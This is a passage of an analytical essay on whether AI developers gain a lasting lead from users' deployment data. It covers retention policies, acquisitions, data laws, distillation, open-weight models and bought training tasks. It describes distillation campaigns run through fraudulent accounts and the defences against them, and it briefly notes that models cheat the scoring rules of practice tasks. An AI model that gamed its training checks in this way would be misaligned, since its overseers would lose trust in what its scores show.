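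*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no figures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

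OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep zero retention available and previewed software that would look for patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of each alert. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs.

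Anthropic soon relaxed its data retention requirement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data, but alerts go straight to the customer. Until the system was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from enterprises.

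The reader's prediction was fairly accurate here. These customers objected even to Anthropic storing their data, though it had already promised not to train on it, so they would presumably have resisted a demand to train on it more strongly. But the customers who influenced the new system were unusually powerful. Anthropic says it spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that counts as systemically important worldwide. It might not have noticed if a small wholesaler had threatened to leave.

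The concession was also smaller than the headline on Willing's article suggests. In late November, Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the rule for its strongest models, including the new Fable 5.2, unless it had expressly authorised an exception. OpenAI's promise is limited too, since the company reserves the right in its developer documentation to withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers after written notice. It would then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that its staff couldn't review unless the law required it.

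The reader also says that publishers who sold training data to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now often regret it because they value the data more highly, but doesn't name any of them. The terms on which publishers have sold data make the claim believable. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals, with OpenAI as the buyer in 24. Only 16 had a public price, and only six gave a share of revenue to the people who created the material. News Corp, for instance, agreed to about $250 million over five years. A seller with a fixed fee earns nothing extra if its archive turns out to be worth far more than either side expected.

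These deals mostly cover news, images, academic work and posts on websites, so they are weak evidence of the price of deployment data. They suggest, though, that the wholesaler would have trouble deciding what price to ask. A publisher can look at what another publisher got, but nobody has published a going rate for ten thousand corrected invoices. The developer would also know much better than the wholesaler how much those invoices would improve its model.

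Aspiring for Intelligence's *Own the Data Loop* relays a warning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, that businesses fear AI developers will end up with their "alpha", the knowledge that gives them an edge. It also points out that Palantir, which sells an alternative, benefits if businesses believe him. Businesses may have this fear, but the default business terms already forbid the most obvious way for it to come true.

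### Discounts and conditions

Patel predicts that developers will subsidise customers who let models train on their work, much as Google gives away search. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. Some API customers who share their requests and the model's answers get free tokens each day, up to a million on its bigger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. Customers who share their evaluations can run up to seven a week free. Customers also pay less to use a model they have customised through reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains it by trial and error, if they share the data from that training.

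For a small firm this could be a good deal. The wholesaler handles about 200 invoices each working day. If each took 5,000 tokens, a million free tokens would cover all of them. A bank with thousands of agents would hardly notice the saving, and OpenAI doesn't let Enterprise or zero-retention customers share their requests and answers.

The scheme also fits Patel's prediction poorly in the kind of data it collects. He expects developers to pay most for records of hard, economically important work, but OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. That excludes most of what the wholesaler's clerk handles. The free tokens don't cover tool use, which agents depend on, and the newest model on the list is GPT-5.6 Sol, a generation behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI seems to be buying a broad sample of ordinary use, and probably some goodwill among small software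 companies.

Patel also predicts that developers may refuse their best models to firms that won't allow training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this in its current business terms. Anthropic's retention rule comes closest, since firms had to give up something they valued to get the strongest model. If a customer without retention sent a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's API returned an error with instructions to switch retention on. A developer could use the same kind of check to require permission to train.

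Competition probably stopped Anthropic from holding firm. In its risk report, the company warned that the rule could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt it, and they didn't. A developer with a long lead would be in a stronger position, because customers that refused its terms would have to use a much weaker model. Conditions on access are therefore more likely to enlarge an existing lead than to create one. If several developers imposed the same condition at once, customers would have no alternative, but each developer would gain by dropping it while the others kept it.

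Customers might avoid this choice if an agent could learn on the job without sending anything back to its developer, as the reader who replied to DePue suggests. Microsoft has begun to sell something like it. In his Stratechery interview, Nadella agreed that what a model learns from a customer's records would be exclusive to that customer. What the wholesaler's agent learned this way would not help the bakery chain. Nadella also agreed that customisation this deep is possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models, so the customer would keep what the model learned but become more dependent on Microsoft.

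### Buying a company that already has the users

A developer that can't get permission from customers can buy a company that deals with them every day. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. It completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026).

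The deal was attractive because Cursor already had a method for turning programmers' responses into a better model every few hours, while xAI had a lot of computing power but trailed in capability. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months and would soon release it in both companies' products. In the statement Fortune quotes, SpaceX didn't say whether the training had used records of Cursor customers' work. Buying Cursor doesn't settle whether SpaceX may train on those records, since Cursor's existing promises to its users still apply under a new owner. But SpaceX could offer new terms to anyone who keeps using the product.

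A purchase like this can also lose the buyer access to another company's models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and wouldn't give it any future models in the meantime. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

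OpenAI didn't mention users' data as a reason for its decision, but the decision affects who collects that data. While Cursor offered OpenAI's models, it could observe how programmers responded to them. OpenAI supplied the models as a business service, so it couldn't train on those programmers' work unless its custom contract with Cursor allowed it. If a programmer moves from Cursor to an individual Codex account, OpenAI may train on her tasks by default. Losing Cursor as a customer could therefore give OpenAI more data to train on, even if its models are used less.

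It is unclear how many programmers will move. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, notes that they can still connect supported OpenAI models to Cursor through their own API accounts. IDC thinks the decision turns access to models into a competitive weapon and pushes model developers to tie their models more closely to their own products. If other developers follow OpenAI, independent products that let customers switch between models will become rarer. Nadella expected no single model to dominate mainly because customers use several, often through products like these.

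DePue goes further and suggests buying companies, or running them at a loss, to get their data. This would suit work that outsiders never see. A wholesaler that loses £1 million a year would be cheap for OpenAI or Google if a model could learn from its records most of what wholesalers' accounts departments do. But the developer would need to respect the confidentiality of the firm's suppliers and customers, who never agreed to have their data used for training.

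### What the law makes companies share

The best-known order to share usage data came in September 2025, when a US court told Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and records of how people interact with results, but not its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026. The order would help a company build a search engine, including one that an AI agent could use. It applies only to Google and doesn't cover records of agents doing work such as filing invoices.

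Europe's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymizing personal data. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should do this, including whether developers of AI chatbots can claim the data. Even if they can, they will get records of people searching, which are very different from records of a clerk correcting an AI agent.

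The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, fits the wholesaler's situation more closely. It lets the owner of a connected machine obtain the data the machine produces and pass them to another company. If the wholesaler's vans record faults and mileage, it could send those records to a developer whose agent checks repair bills. It couldn't use this right to send them to a company that the Digital Markets Act classes as a gatekeeper, such as Google or Microsoft, because legislators didn't want to give the largest technology companies even more data.

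The Data Act also lets customers of cloud services take their data with them when they change supplier. This right probably covers many AI services sold over the internet, and the data would include the wholesaler's inputs and the outputs it received. The supplier can withhold its own trade secrets, so it might be able to keep a fork of the model's weights trained on the clerk's corrections, even if the wholesaler could take the corrections themselves.

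None of these laws makes an AI developer share its customers' deployment data with rivals. A rule that required this might soften competition, as in Hagiu and Wright's model, and would conflict with the promises developers have made to businesses. If Anthropic has agreed not to train on a bank's conversations, the bank is unlikely to accept a rule that lets OpenAI train on them. The Data Act avoids this conflict because the customer decides where the records go. The wholesaler can give its corrections to a new supplier, but that supplier can't demand those of the other wholesalers the old one served.

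## How rivals can get the same learning without the users

A developer can't make a rival share the corrections that clerks at other firms gave the rival's accounts agent, but the developer might not need them. It could copy what the agent does, start from a model that another developer gives away, pay accountants to write practice tasks, or hire people who know how the rival trained its agent. Some of these options cost very little, while others are realistic only for companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars.

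### Copying a model through its answers

Suppose corrections from thousands of clerks have taught one developer's agent to file van repairs as a running cost. The corrections stay on the developer's servers, but they affect how the agent files every repair invoice. A rival can make up 10,000 invoices, pay to have the agent file them, and train its own model to file them the same way. This technique, called distillation, gives the rival the rule about repairs without the clerks' corrections.

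*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay arguing that models are weak wherever their training data are thin, describes how rivals have done this before. OpenAI spent a lot of time and money on human annotators to make ChatGPT good at conversation. Soon after its release, datasets of chat histories appeared, and others trained models on them. The developers of the first reasoning models hid the models' reasoning to prevent similar copying, but other reasoning models quickly followed. The essay concludes that no developer that sells access to its model can stay ahead for long.

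Collecting another model's answers can be cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Moonshot generated over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, the exchanges would have cost about $510,000. Copying at this scale also requires advanced chips, as Anthropic points out.

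A copy made this way has predictable gaps. According to the essay, a model trained only on good answers never learns explicitly what makes an answer bad. It also doesn't learn the limits of its own knowledge. If the original agent asks the clerk about invoices it finds confusing, the copy learns to ask about the same kind, even though different ones may confuse it. A copier can partly fix the first problem by having the stronger model grade answers as well as write them, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did. But a copier, like Millidge's hive mind, still misses whatever it doesn't think to ask about.

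### The dispute over copying in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of trying to copy its models, citing more than 16 million exchanges in total. OpenAI and Google said that month that others had tried to copy their models too, according to Lawfare. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US officials accused it of large-scale distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September, three US security agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy (CyberScoop).

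The public evidence is thinner than the accusations suggest. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic says the progress of the developers it accuses depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't estimate how much. It also uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

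Anthropic's defences include software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, stricter checks on new customers, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April the three companies were sharing information about copying through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Stopping even some of the copying could matter, because in the two-developer example a small difference in copying determined whether the lead grew or shrank.

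But one developer's defences may just send copiers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes unverified reports that the two companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct copying. Such records may be more useful than answers to made-up questions, and if they include real users' requests and complaints, they give the buyer second-hand deployment data.

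The quality of the copies is also disputed. A White House memo in April said models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One (2026)). In July, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If distillation contributed much to K3, the memo understated how well such models can perform. But Moonshot's low Arena rank in November suggests this parity didn't last.

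### Starting from an open-weight model

A rival that downloads an open-weight model gets everything the weights contain, including whatever the original developer learned from its own users and, if the developer distilled other companies' models, from their users. The download is free, but the rival still needs chips and engineers to run the model and train it further. It also lacks whatever the best closed models have gained in the meantime.

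That gap is fairly short. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In Epoch AI's August scores, Moonshot trailed Anthropic by about five points, or four and a half months of progress at the recent rate, which fits these estimates. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. By Patel's dates, that was less than four months after Mythos's public release, but about seven months after Anthropic began using it internally.

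These figures probably understate the gap in skills that models learn from deployment. Benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody can write down and mark, so any developer can train models on similar ones. *The Jagged AI Frontier* suggests that this is why some models do very well on benchmarks but disappoint their users. It also suggests that large developers avoid the problem by using private tests based on real users' conversations. Developers of open-weight models see less of their users' work, so they would have to buy or copy what closed developers learn from customers, which could add months to the gap.

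There may be no gap in skills that only one firm needs, because that firm can train an open-weight model on its own corrections.

The supply of these models also depends on developers' willingness to keep releasing them. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. OpenAI, by contrast, has added open-weight models, though it keeps the weights of its flagship models private. A developer that catches up by releasing its weights may have less reason to keep releasing them once it reaches the frontier.

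### Buying practice instead of collecting it

A developer without accounting customers can pay accountants to write tasks, such as filing a doubtful repair bill. Engineers build the mock ledger and the scoring rule. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, report most of the prices below. The last row is an estimate from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

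| Purchase | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One practice task | $200–2,000, and very occasionally $20,000 |
| Simple replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| Computing needed to train on one task | About $2,400 over the task's life |

For its estimate, Mechanize assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens on each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has a reason to emphasise how much computing a bad one wastes. A developer running its own model would probably pay less than $15 per million tokens, but the computing may still cost more than the task.

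Developers spend heavily on this material. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe that OpenAI spends even more on data, and that Surge, one of the largest suppliers of expert data, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion.

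Whether buying data helps rivals keep up depends partly on whether suppliers sell it to one developer or to many. Kourabi and Patel say most of the companies that build environments sell them under exclusive contracts. But suppose a company could sell a set of accounting tasks to any number of developers for $1 million each, or to a single developer for $4.5 million. It would earn more from an exclusive sale if there were three possible buyers, but more from selling to all of them if there were six. The fewer well-funded developers there are, the more reason suppliers have to sell exclusively and give one developer an advantage.

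Kourabi and Patel think Surge's customers include Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the leading American developers, and that access to training environments played "a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Such access is an alternative explanation for some of the progress that Anthropic attributes to distillation. Neither Anthropic nor SemiAnalysis has separated the two effects, and both may be right, since a developer could buy tasks from Surge and also train on Claude's answers.

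Even exclusive tasks may not keep a skill exclusive for long. The accountant who writes a task for one developer still knows how to classify a van repair, and another supplier can hire her next month. The original supplier also learns how to build a good mock ledger and how models cheat on it, and can use that experience on another developer's order.

The wholesaler gets much less from this market. If five developers buy the same accounting tasks, the wholesaler will have five good agents to choose from and may pay less for them, but it will own none of them. It couldn't sensibly buy the tasks itself, because a set of 10,000 at $2,000 each would cost $20 million, and Mechanize estimates that computing would add another $24 million. A set that size wouldn't be excessive, since DeepSeek used about 24,700 coding tasks for a single model. Shared suppliers can therefore keep rich developers level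 with each other without making the developers' customers any less dependent.

### What bought practice leaves out

DeepSeek could extract its coding tasks from GitHub, a public site where programmers store code and record their changes. Kourabi and Patel describe a similar project that began with 450,000 proposed changes and used software to find 21,336 that would work as tasks. There is no similar public source of wholesalers' ledgers. Practice tasks are therefore easiest to create in programming, where developers need customers' data least.

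For office work, somebody has to build the software and invent the cases. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have an AI system produce a poor imitation. Their interviewees cared most about stopping models from cheating the scoring rule, which can take many rounds of testing. Managing experts is harder than hiring them, because a developer has to check that contractors aren't getting an AI system to do the work. These difficulties support some of Reed's doubts about simulation, but developers wouldn't keep buying environments if none worked.

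Bought tasks are also limited to what someone thought to ask for. An accountant writing a task would probably include van repairs, but might not think of a garage that puts two vans on one bill or a supplier that changes its name mid-year. A developer with customers finds out about these cases when its agent gets them wrong. Barber and Denain report that Cursor can build training tasks from its users' data. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its spreadsheets and documents, although Kourabi and Patel suggest that internal politics had slowed its use of that knowledge for training. So even where developers buy most of their training tasks, those with users have a better idea of what to buy.

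Rivals can get some of that knowledge from software companies. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and both Shopify and Stripe, a payments company. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think the software companies probably help design tasks. An accounting-software company knows where thousands of clerks get stuck, so a developer working with one could learn about common problems without serving any wholesalers itself. But the software company could refuse, just as Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site.

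Developers with enough money can also buy real records. Kourabi and Patel believe that failed start-ups are selling their private code to buyers who want to make training tasks from it. A bankrupt wholesaler's ledger might be similarly useful, though it would show only one firm's habits and contain its suppliers' prices.

### Hiring people and copying methods

An engineer who moves to a rival brings experience that isn't in any dataset. She might know which user responses improve a model, which ones it learns to exploit, and how many records an update needs. This could save her new employer months of failed experiments, but she can't legally take the users' corrections themselves.

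It is hard to tell how much such moves have helped anyone catch up. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. An indictment isn't proof, and it doesn't show whether the secrets improved anyone's model. Moves that break no law are far more common but leave even less evidence.

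A shared supplier can reveal a developer's plans even if it never resells a task, and developers seem to take this risk seriously. After Meta acquired Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of training data, several other developers mostly stopped using it. Kourabi and Patel say these developers didn't want Meta to have access to the data they demanded most. Some of Scale's staff joined Meta's main AI group, mostly as managers. Barber and Denain's interviewees say developers also cite secrecy as a reason for building environments themselves.

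Rivals can learn many methods from published work, without hiring anyone. In its technical report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek explained how to pass the model's reasoning on to smaller models by training them on R1's worked answers. Cursor has described its live training in enough detail for a competitor with users of its own to attempt something similar.

### What a four-month lag is worth

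Someone who expects the leader to pull away might accept all of this but argue that rivals will always lag behind, because by the time they have copied what the leader's model could do in June, it will have learned from another four months of customers' work.

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how quickly the leader is improving. Suppose the leader's agent halves its mistakes every *H* months. A rival that stays four months behind will make 2^(4/*H*) times as many. The table shows how many invoices the rival misfiles out of 1,000 when the leader misfiles 10.

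| Time the leader takes to halve its mistakes | Rival's mistakes |
|---|---|
| Two years | 11 |
| One year | 13 |
| Four months | 20 |
| Two months | 40 |
| One month | 160 |

If halving an agent's mistakes takes two years, few wholesalers would notice that a rival's agent is four months behind. If it takes one month, the rival's agent makes sixteen times as many mistakes, and hardly anyone would choose it. Faster progress also widens a four-month gap in general capability. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is just under five points, but it would be 14 if continual learning tripled that pace.

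Such rapid improvement is unlikely to last long in any one job, and once it slows, the lag will matter less. A lag hurts the rival more when the job keeps changing. If criminals use a new invoice fraud for two months and then abandon it, a developer that is always four months late will never stop it in time. The leader could also use each four-month advantage to sign up wholesalers who then find it hard to leave.

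Faster learning by the leader doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag, because a rival can copy today's version of the model as easily as last month's. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a rival switches that quickly, most of the delay would come from its own training and testing, which it could try to speed up.

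A developer can prevent copying by keeping its best model in-house. *The Jagged AI Frontier* argues that such models are the source of lasting advantage because outsiders can't distil them. But holding a model back, as with Mythos, cuts it off from customers' work. A developer that wants to learn from that work has to release the model, which exposes the resulting improvements to copying in a way that secret research doesn't.

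### Capital as a substitute for users

Moonshot, whose backers included Alibaba and Tencent, got close to the frontier with a small business and far fewer paying customers than its American rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million when it released Kimi K3, and that investors had put in $2 billion in May at a valuation of over $20 billion. That single round gave Moonshot about ten times its annual revenue to spend.

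Money matters even more for the most expensive substitutes. The $44 million set of accounting tasks would cost Moonshot more than a fifth of its annual revenue. OpenAI was expected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and the same set would add about 0.2% to that bill. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments. A start-up could therefore get all the practice tasks it needed and still lack the chips to train a frontier model on them.

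If these substitutes work well, the developer with the most users won't necessarily pull ahead, but perhaps only a few companies will keep up with it. Google and Meta can pay for computing, tasks and researchers with profits from their other businesses. A new developer has to persuade investors to cover those costs before it has many customers.

Distillation and open-weight models are the cheapest substitutes, so they help developers with little money the most. If the large developers block distillation, their poorer rivals will have to buy more tasks and hire more experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could afford to do the same, so their shared defences against distillation might widen their lead over everyone else without helping any of them pull ahead of the other two.
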